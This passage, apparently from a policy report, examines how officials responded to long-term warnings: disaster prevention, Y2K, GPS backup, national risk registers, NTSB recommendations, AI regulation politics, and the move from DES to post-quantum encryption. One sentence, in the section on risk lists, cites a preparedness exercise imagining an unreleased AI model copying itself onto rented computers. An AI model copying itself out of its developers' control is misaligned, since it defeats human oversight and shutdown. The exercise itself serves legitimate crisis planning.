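They concluded that voters seemed interested only in relief. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that this study had measured votes, not opinions. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. When participants judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for their plans, extra spending on prevention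 won 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of the 11 measures that legislatures had put to them, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of such measures on all subjects. With so few measures, the difference is small, since the average rate would have meant about eight approvals. The results show that voters will pay for prevention when asked, but not that they prefer it to other spending.

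The two studies can be reconciled. Participants in the survey knew exactly what each governor had spent, but real voters rarely hear about a drainage scheme, so they may value prevention and still give officials no credit for it. Short said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials are wrong to expect no reward from voters. That claim is too strong for spending that nobody notices, but it is a good reason to publicise spending on prevention.

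Officials may not try to act early, because they misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. But state legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

Only part of this applies to technology. The $15 figure depends on floods and levees, so it can't tell us the value of a new payment code. Governments also seldom send cheques to victims of technical failures, so relief competes less with prevention. But taxpayers fund levees, while technology rules often make particular companies pay, and those companies can lobby much harder. The invisibility of successful prevention probably matters in both cases. Nobody can rerun a hurricane without the levee, but a cryptographer can break the old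 code in a laboratory to show officials what would have happened.

### The year 2000 problem

Governments and companies did pay enormous sums to prevent failures from the Y2K bug. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save computer memory, which was expensive. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1970 would subtract 70 from 99 in 1999 and get 29, but in 2000 it would subtract 70 from 0 and get −70. The same fault could disrupt anything that depended on dates, from pensions to the expiry of bank cards.

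The programmer Bob Bemer warned about the year 2000 date problem in the 1970s, to little effect. The US Social Security Administration began work on its systems in 1989, but most organisations started much later. In September 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager published a widely read warning in the magazine Computerworld. In February 1998 President Clinton appointed one official, John Koskinen, to coordinate the federal effort. Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds that October, five years after de Jager's article and 14 months before the deadline.

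Officials had unusually good reasons to act. Everyone knew the date, and Clinton would still be president when it came, so he could not leave a disaster to his successor. Each organisation would also suffer if its own computers failed. Company directors feared lawsuits, and the securities regulator told listed companies to disclose how ready they were. A House subcommittee gave federal agencies letter grades for their progress, which made delay embarrassing.

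The US Commerce Department estimated that fixing the Y2K bug cost the country about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, including more than $8 billion for the federal government. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily could not process images from some spy satellites, and a few days earlier thousands of card terminals in British shops had stopped working. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

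Many people concluded that the money had been wasted. The economist John Quiggin made this case most carefully. Countries such as Italy and Russia, which had done far less than the United States, had few serious problems, and so did the many schools and small firms that had made little effort. If the danger had been as great as the consultants claimed, some of these should have suffered badly. Quiggin argued that organisations could have left less important systems alone and repaired whatever broke.

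The comparison is informative but not conclusive, because countries that spent less generally relied less on computers. They also used software that American companies had already corrected, and late starters could copy methods that others had paid to develop. The fault was real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also demonstrate the failure in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, which flood planners can't do with a flood.

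The total cost of $100 billion is less alarming beside the size of the economy. It was about three and a half days' output for the United States, which produced roughly $10 trillion of goods and services in 2000. Repairs to banks, power companies and benefit systems could plausibly have prevented a loss of that size. Some of the money also bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway. Quiggin's evidence is strongest against the last and least important repairs, but gives little reason to think the banks should have waited.

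People who doubt a warning about technology still compare it to the year 2000 problem, which they regard as a panic over nothing, while computer specialists cite the same case as proof that early work is worthwhile. Some campaigners for replacing old encryption have named their own deadline "Y2Q" after it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made officials less willing to listen to later warnings. It did no obvious harm to the career of Koskinen, who later became head of the US tax agency.

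### A risk that belongs to several offices

Every computer with the year 2000 fault belonged to somebody, so it was clear who had to fix it. Other risks have no single organisation responsible for them. The office that could reduce the danger may not be the one that would suffer from it, and each office can reasonably say that another should pay. The Cipher Brief essay describes a similar gap inside governments, where analysts' work ends when they deliver a warning and nobody has the job of turning it into a decision.

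GPS, the US satellite navigation system, shows how long such a gap can last. Its satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A small transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that a receiver reports a false position (spoofing). Phone networks, banks and power grids also use GPS to synchronise their clocks, so losing the signal can affect these services too.

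In the 1990s the US government planned to make GPS the country's only radio navigation system by 2010. A presidential commission called for a study of the risks first, and in May 1998 the White House gave the task to the Department of Transportation. The department's own research centre, the Volpe Center, completed the study, *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System*, in August 2001. According to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001), security concerns inside the government had delayed publication for many months.

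The Volpe Center concluded that better equipment could reduce interference with GPS but not eliminate it, and that the system would become a "tempting target" as more people relied on it. It considered the most serious consequences very unlikely and thought some uses did not need a backup system. It advised the transport industry and its regulators to decide how much risk was acceptable for each critical use, what reducing that risk would cost and "how such costs are to be funded". The centre did not answer the funding question, which was the hardest of the three.

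The obvious backup was Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio stations with far stronger signals than GPS. In March 2002 the transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, promised to keep adequate backups wherever GPS was critical to transport, as AirTAP's *GPS Back-Up Plan* (2002) reported. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security chose an improved version, eLoran, as the national backup. The next administration called Loran-C obsolete, and in February 2010 the Coast Guard switched it off. The government expected to save $190 million over five years, or about 12 cents per American a year.

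The decision made sense for the Coast Guard, which paid for Loran-C from its own budget even though most sailors had moved to GPS. Many of those who stood to gain from eLoran were phone companies and banks, which were not the Coast Guard's responsibility. These companies weren't paying for Loran-C and had little reason to notice it was closing.

In December 2018 Congress tried to make one department responsible by ordering the transportation secretary to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing. Legislators had moved the measure out of that year's defence bill, partly to make clear that civilian agencies were responsible, according to *GPS Backup Provision Moved Out of Defense Bill, Into Civil Dept Legislation* (2018) from the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such backups. But the order applied only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the secretary had no guaranteed budget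 for the work.

Progress was slow even with funding. In March 2019 four members of the House of Representatives complained that the department had little to show for the substantial sum it had received to demonstrate backup technologies (Inside GNSS's *DOT to Congress* (2019)). In January 2021 the department told Congress that suitable technologies were mature enough to adopt. It then decided to act mainly as a "clearing house" that tests products and encourages others to buy them. Inside GNSS's *5 DOT Awards for CPNT Show Continued Engagement, But Challenges Remain* (2025) describes a further round of five contracts. The Volpe Center finished testing the first round of products in June 2025 and delivered its report in March 2026.

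In June 2026, the RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) marked a "bittersweet anniversary" of the foundation's 2019 visit to thank the sponsors of the 2018 law. The country still had no national backup for GPS timing. The response lag was 17 years if the law counts as the first binding measure, but it is more than 25 years and still growing if only a working system counts.

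GPS interference has become common. The International Air Transport Association found that the rate at which airliners lost their GPS signal rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by that August. If growth was steady, the number doubled about every three months. But such growth can reverse, because most of the interference came from armed forces in or near war zones.

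Accidents have drawn attention to GPS interference, but it is hard to show that interference caused them. The RNT Foundation's *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) illustrates the danger with the Azerbaijan Airlines crash of December 2024, which killed 38 people, but Russian forces had also fired on that aircraft. The journalist Graham Warwick severely criticised US regulators in Aviation Week's *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* (2026), after the crash of a small King Air aircraft that year raised new concerns about GPS.

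The government's caution has a reasonable defence. The Federal Aviation Administration kept part of its network of ground beacons, so airliners over the United States have another way to navigate. A single national timing system might also have locked the country into the wrong technology, and companies can buy accurate clocks of their own. But a phone company that saves money on clocks doesn't bear all the harm from a failure, since its customers may be unable to call an ambulance. Leaving the choice to each company will therefore produce less protection than the public would want. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) reports that interest in eLoran was growing again by August 2026.

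### Lists of risks and tests of readiness

A government can stop departments from each leaving a danger to the others by putting it on an official list and naming one of them to lead on it. The British government does this with its National Security Risk Assessment, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and it publishes a version called the National Risk Register. Officials can see which risks they are responsible for, and Parliament can ask what they have done about them.

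A high place on a national risk register doesn't mean the country is ready. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020. Planners had noticed the danger of a pandemic and assigned it to a department, but they had prepared for a disease that behaved differently from Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

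The criteria for the list can also exclude new technologies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a trend is listed only once it is within two years, a rule that takes four years to make would come too late.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer testing what a government can do to ranking what might happen. For example, officials can imagine that an unreleased AI model has copied itself onto rented computers, then ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is. The equivalent question for GPS is how many hours each phone network could keep accurate time without a signal.

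This approach has its own biases. US emergency planners once worked out what they needed from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and this skewed the results. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by covering every combination of a few chosen features, such as whether somebody caused the crisis on purpose. Their trial shows that the method is workable, but it covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so it doesn't show that the method improves decisions. Britain has begun something similar for emergencies in general. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time outsiders or colleagues acted as critics looking for weaknesses.

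Putting a single department in charge of preparing for a crisis can fail when the crisis is too large for one department to handle. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single lead department to prepare for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The health department could plan for hospitals, but not for closed schools and businesses. Preparing for a GPS failure raises a similar problem, since a transport department has little authority over the banks that rely on GPS. Whoever is responsible also needs money and some power over the other offices involved.

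### A duty to answer

Governments can also make advice harder to ignore. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days by law to reply in writing, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable or reasons for refusing. The board publishes the exchange, judges whether the reply is acceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or stops pursuing it.

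The board reports that, over its history, recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone, but it doesn't prove that the duty to answer works. The figure includes recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and others who have no legal duty to answer, and the board may avoid proposals it expects recipients to reject. A change to a training manual also counts the same as one that costs an industry billions of dollars.

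Expensive recommendations can take decades to carry out. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board called for technology that stops a train automatically when the driver misses a signal. It repeated the advice after many later accidents. In September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress passed a law requiring the technology on many lines. Railways finished installing it in December 2020, half a century after the board first recommended it.

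Officials can therefore meet a duty to answer and still delay acting. Mineta answered the GPS study within six months and accepted the need for backups, yet the government switched off Loran-C eight years later. The safety board is an outside body that keeps checking after the first reply. Had such a body kept the GPS recommendations open, the Coast Guard and its department would at least have had to explain in public what would replace Loran-C. This would suit warnings about capability trends particularly well, because the outside body could reopen a refused recommendation whenever the trend passed an agreed level. The safety board mostly responds to accidents, though, and officials take its advice seriously partly because people have already died.

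### How a warning becomes a party issue

All these remedies become harder to use once a danger divides the political parties, because an official who acts may then have to defy colleagues as well as the people who would bear the burden. The year 2000 computer problem largely avoided this division. A Republican and a Democrat jointly led the Senate's special committee on it, and neither party had a long-standing position on the issue.

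AI also began without clear party positions. The survey in *How new issues become polarized* reached 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Nearly two-thirds thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed much more about the form of regulation and about particular uses of AI:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
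|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| The risks of personalised recommendations outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Only about 2 per cent of the invited legislators took part, and roughly 43 of the participants were Democrats. The small gaps in the table could easily be due to chance, but the large ones probably aren't.

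The researchers also followed four laws through three state legislatures and found that a party dispute can be set off by how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, or which existing area of policy it becomes attached to. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial ran into trouble when supporters said the software could be racially biased. They dropped the requirement to show that it was free of bias and argued instead that the public should be able to see how it worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

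In Illinois, the choice of remedy affected political support. In 2019 both parties backed a law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a group of Republicans opposed a proposal that some employers also report the race of applicants they had rejected or hired, even though it included no penalties.

Two Colorado laws suggest that who testifies also matters. In 2021, insurance companies opposed civil rights and consumer groups over a bill on the use of AI in insurance. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition in policing and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. But the academics may not have made the difference, because the bills differed in many other ways, including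 whether they regulated companies or public bodies.

People who stand to lose money from a new technology can also help a warning succeed. A leading supporter of the Idaho bill was the trade association for companies that insure bail, which would lose business if software led judges to release more people without bail. That interest doesn't make the concern about secret software wrong. Usually those who would pay for early action are organised and those who would benefit are not, but sometimes the reverse is true. AI developers had little presence in these early debates, but their lobbying has since become better organised.

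An expert who wants support from both parties might therefore describe a danger in technical terms, propose a modest first step and let independent specialists present it. But in Idaho, supporters won every vote by giving up the part of the bill that dealt directly with bias, and one Illinois legislator feared that merely notifying applicants would give employers cover to use unfair software. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how many warnings failed because supporters refused to compromise, or how often a modest first step led to a second.

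## Encryption: fifty years of warnings about faster computers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a secret number, which a computer stores as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Each added bit doubles the number of keys a thief may have to try, but barely slows down the intended readers.

An attacker with enough computing power can try every key, so a key of fixed length gets weaker as computers get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, each extra bit adds about two years of protection. Experts have been warning the US government about this since the 1970s, so encryption provides an unusually long record of how officials respond to a capability trend.

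### The dispute over the 56-bit key

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, asked for a way to protect sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted a design from a family it had developed mainly for banks. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau published the specifications in March 1975 and received many comments on their security. It issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

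A DES key had 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman thought this was too few. In June 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could break DES in roughly a day, as O'Reilly's *Breaking DES* recounts. The machine would use a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. Together they could try every key in 20 hours, a search that would take one chip almost 2,300 years. Only a rich government could have paid for the machine at the time, but Diffie and Hellman expected its price to fall quickly.

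The National Bureau of Standards had already taken this objection seriously. In 1976 it asked a workshop of computer specialists to work out how to design a machine that could recover DES keys. The participants broadly agreed that a machine able to do this within a day was unlikely before 1990 and would cost tens of millions of dollars. Another workshop that September examined the mathematics, and Branstad, Gait and Katzke answered several of the critics' main questions in their report on it. The bureau kept the 56-bit key and planned to review the standard every five years.

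The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and breaks other countries' codes, had advised on the design of DES. Senate investigators reported in 1978 that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the method. The NSA also vouched for DES, saying it knew of no mathematical weakness in it. The agency's two jobs conflicted, because a longer key would have protected American banks but also anyone abroad whose messages the agency wanted to read. Nobody has shown that this conflict determined the key length, but it gave critics good reason to distrust the agency's advice.

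Diffie and Hellman probably did underestimate the price. In 1993 an engineer at the telecommunications company Bell-Northern Research published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. A slower version that took a day to try every key would have cost about $300,000. If the price had been halving every two years, the slower machine would have cost about $75 million in 1977, nearly four times Diffie and Hellman's estimate. But at that rate, the price would have fallen to their estimate in less than four years. The government's experts had a fair point about the price, but it made little difference to whether a standard meant to last for decades needed a longer key.

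A longer key would also have been easy to provide. DES already set aside 64 bits for each key but used eight of them only to catch errors. Using all 64 for secrecy would have made guessing the key 256 times harder, enough to offset about 16 years of falling computing prices if they halve every two years.

### Renewing DES until a machine broke it

Each time officials reviewed DES, they lacked a suitable replacement. In the mid-1980s the NSA itself planned to stop endorsing the standard and offered its own secret methods instead. Banks objected that they had invested in DES and had no suitable alternative, so the bureau renewed it in 1988. NIST renewed it again in 1993, the year the $1 million design appeared. Both renewals were defensible, since withdrawing DES without a replacement could have left data less safe. But officials were wrong to finish each review without starting work on a replacement,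 because the next review was then bound to reach the same result.

US export policy also favoured short keys. In the 1990s the government restricted the export of strong encryption, partly so that its agencies could still read foreign messages. From late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for officials to recover the keys. The government responsible for replacing DES therefore also had reasons to prolong its use.

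NIST finally announced a search for a replacement for DES in January 1997. That year, volunteers linked thousands of ordinary computers over the internet and found a DES key in about three months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then set out to show how cheaply a purpose-built machine could do the same. In July 1998 its machine took 56 hours to find the key to a test message, which read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." EFF reported that the machine took less than a year to build, cost under $250,000 and tested more than 88 billion keys a second.

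The group was somewhat lucky, since its machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days, still fast enough to embarrass the government. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key in under 23 hours, and EFF (1999) accused the government of endangering national infrastructure with "encryption policies favoring DES".

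That October NIST told agencies to use single DES only in older systems. For other uses it preferred Triple DES, which applies the method three times with different keys. In November 2001 it adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose keys have 128, 192 or 256 bits, and in May 2005 it withdrew DES. Response lag depends on which of these steps counts as the answer to Diffie and Hellman's paper of June 1977:

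| Official measure | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a replacement begins | January 1997 | 19 years 7 months |
| NIST limits single DES to older systems | October 1999 | 22 years 4 months |
| AES becomes a standard | November 2001 | 24 years 5 months |
| NIST withdraws DES | May 2005 | 27 years 11 months |

The lead time was 21 years and 1 month, measured to EFF's demonstration. Only the search for a replacement began before the demonstration, and it protected nobody until it produced a standard. The true lead time may have been shorter, because a government that had built such a machine earlier would have kept it secret.

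Officials noticed the warning at once and accepted that computers would get faster, but they judged the danger to be distant. The bureau was clearly responsible for the standard. The response failed at the last step, because for twenty years nobody had both the job of developing a successor and a reason to begin. Exponential growth bias may have made the danger seem further away than it was, but it can't explain why the government renewed the standard after 1990, when its own experts had thought a machine might become possible.

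### Did the standard serve its purpose?

Defenders of DES can reasonably say that it worked for two decades. It gave banks a common method that outsiders could examine, when many organisations would otherwise have used a worse one or none. The mathematics also resisted attack well. The first shortcut that academic researchers published, in the early 1990s, required about 1.1 million gigabytes of data chosen by the attacker and encrypted with a single key. Trying every key was still the practical way to break DES, as the critics had said in 1977.

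This defence is strongest for payments. A thief who decodes a bank transfer a few years after it went through usually gains little, and an attack costing millions of dollars makes sense only for a very valuable target. The defence is weaker for anything that must stay secret for a long time. Anyone who had recorded a diplomatic cable or a company's plans in 1985 could have read them cheaply by the end of the 1990s, even if the sender had since switched to better encryption. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that this didn't happen, since successful eavesdroppers keep quiet.

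### The warning about quantum computers

DES and AES need the same secret key at both ends, so two strangers on the internet use a public-key method to agree on that key over an open connection. Software companies use similar methods to sign their updates, so that a computer can check where an update came from. RSA, developed in the late 1970s, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys.

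In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could solve both problems quickly. His method finds how often a pattern of numbers repeats. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep only the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. The pattern for a real RSA key is far too long for an ordinary computer to measure, but a quantum computer could find its length.

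Longer keys solved the problem with DES, but they are a poor defence against Shor's method. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes the quantum calculation take only about eight times as long. Users need post-quantum cryptography, which is based on different mathematics and which cryptographers first had to invent and test.

Officials took some time to treat this as their problem. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA was still urging people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. In 2015 the agency told those who had not yet moved to save their money and "prepare for the upcoming quantum resistant algorithm transition". The wording and timing puzzled many cryptographers, and some wondered whether the NSA knew of a weakness in elliptic curves.

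NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and invited researchers around the world to submit designs and attack each other's. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the subject between April 2018 and September 2025. The process was slow so that researchers had time to find flaws. In 2022, two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had already survived several rounds. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

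The deadlines have become firmer since then. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish the move by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The most important systems must replace their key-agreement methods by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031. NIST's own plan followed in October (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2026). NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and forbid the vulnerable methods under its standards after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

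### How close is the machine?

This trend is harder to plot than the price of computing because estimates of the machine needed to break encryption keep changing. A quantum computer's basic units, called qubits, make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many of them to correct one another. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. By 2025 Gidney had reduced this to fewer than one million qubits and less than a week. IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023. The 2019 estimate required about 18,000 times as many qubits as that chip had, and the 2025 estimate about 900 times as many, a drop due entirely to better methods. Even these figures understate the gap, because the chip's qubits were too unreliable for such a long calculation.

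An official who watched only the size of the machines would have missed most of this progress, just as the officials who set export limits on single computers missed the effect of linking them. By December 2026 nobody had publicly used a quantum computer to break a key of the length people rely on. Bellovin noted on SMBlog that predictions still varied widely on when, or whether, anyone would do so.

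### Why data recorded today is already exposed

A spy can copy encrypted messages now, store them and decode them when a suitable machine exists. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". In an interview with HPCwire (2024), NIST stressed that nobody knew when a quantum computer large enough to decode them would exist, but cited estimates of 10 to 15 years, which would mean between 2034 and 2039.

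Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records in 2030 using an older encryption method, and the records need to stay private for 30 years. If a quantum computer that can break that method arrives in 2039, anyone who copied the records can read them for the last 21 of those years. The hospital can't prevent this by changing its encryption in 2035, because it can't recover the copy. The mathematician Michele Mosca's general rule is that some secrets will come out too early if the years they must last plus the years needed to change systems exceed the years until the computer arrives.

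If a secret must last 30 years and changing systems takes 9, the old encryption must hold for 39 years, but a machine that can break it is forecast in 13. For everything to stay safe, the machine would have to arrive 26 years later than forecast. The result therefore depends far more on the kind of data than on the exact forecast. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas Bellovin does not much care whether somebody can read his Amazon purchases in 75 years.

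Signatures are different because an attacker can't forge one until the machine exists. A forged signature on a software update is dangerous only if computers still accept the old signature method then. This is a good reason for the US government to set its deadline for agreeing on keys a year before the one for signatures.

### The findings of late 2026

People and AI systems then attacked the new standards too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described how the company's model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature method not yet in use. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new standards.

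A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the security of these methods depends on how hard certain searches are in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster. An internal Claude model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit such patterns in quasi-polynomial time.

In a simplified comparison, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work for an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. For a quasi-polynomial attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the work rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Making the problem larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But such formulas describe how the work grows, and work that grows slowly can still be enormous to begin with.

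Anthropic's attack does exactly that. The company had shared its results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and they published their findings the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against NIST's standards, the new method needs vastly more computation than known attacks that were already impractical. The group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards. For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The standards also gain strength by adding more structured pieces rather than enlarging each one, so the improvement doesn't apply to them in a simple way.

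The group expected the attack to improve and couldn't say whether it would ever become practical. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the existing ones with far less effort. It also recommended using the highest security level that each application could support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a method. It asked NIST to approve more designs, including less efficient ones. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but have no repeating pattern to exploit.

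On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their plans, starting with the most critical systems, and called for projections about older methods to be re-examined. This was a quick and proportionate response to published results that experts could check.

### The discoveries that officials would not describe

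A different set of findings caused most of the alarm that week. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin reported that the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

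The NSA had signed both messages, and they were consistent, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented them as a conflict between the government and its own agency. A weakness that poses little danger to shoppers this month can be urgent for people who protect secrets for 75 years. But the agencies had given the public very little help in telling which group they belonged to.

British officials said slightly more. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the methods affected or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The centre kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority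 systems, but Whitehouse stressed that such dates "aren't optional".

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption in several years' time but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they took the findings seriously.

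Outsiders tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove several methods not on the approved list for these networks but allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected their theories, which do not settle which methods are weak. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks that need too much computation to be practical. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Bellovin thought RSA was probably unaffected, since the NSA still accepted it.

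Officials had set their deadlines according to forecasts of quantum computers, but the first serious doubt about methods in use came from AI-assisted mathematics, which the trend in qubits would not have predicted. Organisations that had already replaced their older methods because of the quantum warning were also protected against this danger, as much by luck as by foresight.

### Why the second response came earlier

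Measured from Shor's discovery, the US government was no faster the second time. It took 22 years to begin looking for replacements, compared with almost 20 for DES. But Shor had shown what a hypothetical machine could do, without claiming that anyone was about to build it. Measured from the NSA's statement of 2015, the search began within about a year and produced standards after nine. The larger difference is in what officials achieved before anyone demonstrated an attack:

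| Stage | DES | RSA and elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1977 | 1994 (Shor) or 2015 (NSA) |
| Search for a replacement begins | 1997 | 2016 |
| First replacement standards | 2001 | 2024 |
| First public break by the kind of machine in the warning | 1998 | None by December 2026 |
| Old methods forbidden for federal use | 2005 | After 2035, as planned in October 2026 |

The new encryption standards arrived in time partly because quantum computers are hard to build. If quantum computers had improved as steadily as ordinary chips did after 1977, standards that came 30 years after Shor's discovery might have been too late.

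Officials also had better reasons to act. The NSA had defended the short key in the 1970s, but in 2015 it issued the warning itself, because US government systems relied on the same public-key methods as everyone else. Attackers could collect encrypted data and decrypt it later, so delay was risky even while no machine could yet break the encryption. NIST had chosen AES through an open competition and could use a similar process again. It could ask for replacements without first withdrawing the old methods, which avoided the dilemma it had faced in 1988 and 1993.

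The new methods are also easier to install in some ways. DES was often built into bank equipment that somebody had to replace by hand, while browser makers and large internet companies can now change the encryption on billions of connections through automatic updates. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70 per cent.

### What still slows the change

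The remaining work is harder than that figure suggests. Moody and colleagues write that network protocols, software libraries, hardware, the systems that issue digital certificates, and individual applications all have to change. An organisation sometimes can't switch one until its suppliers have switched another. A browser updates itself in minutes, but a satellite or an industrial controller may have its method of checking signatures built into a chip. The NSA warned that buying equipment without the new protection could mean expensive hardware replacement later.

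Rushing the upgrade is also risky. Soghoian pointed out that hurried changes can take down important systems, and feared an upgrade as large as the year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing. The new standards are also younger than the methods they replace, and researchers could still find a serious flaw in one. The outside panel's advice to combine different methods addresses both problems reasonably well, because operators can replace a bad choice if the system is built to swap methods easily.

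Secrecy makes it harder to decide what to fix first. A hospital with both old elliptic-curve and old RSA equipment would like to know which is in more danger. Publishing the answer might also help foreign spies before most users have switched to newer methods, so the government's silence is defensible for a while, but less so if replacing everything takes until 2035. NIST had promised a faster timetable for giving up the older methods, but its statement of 3 December did not name any of the methods affected.

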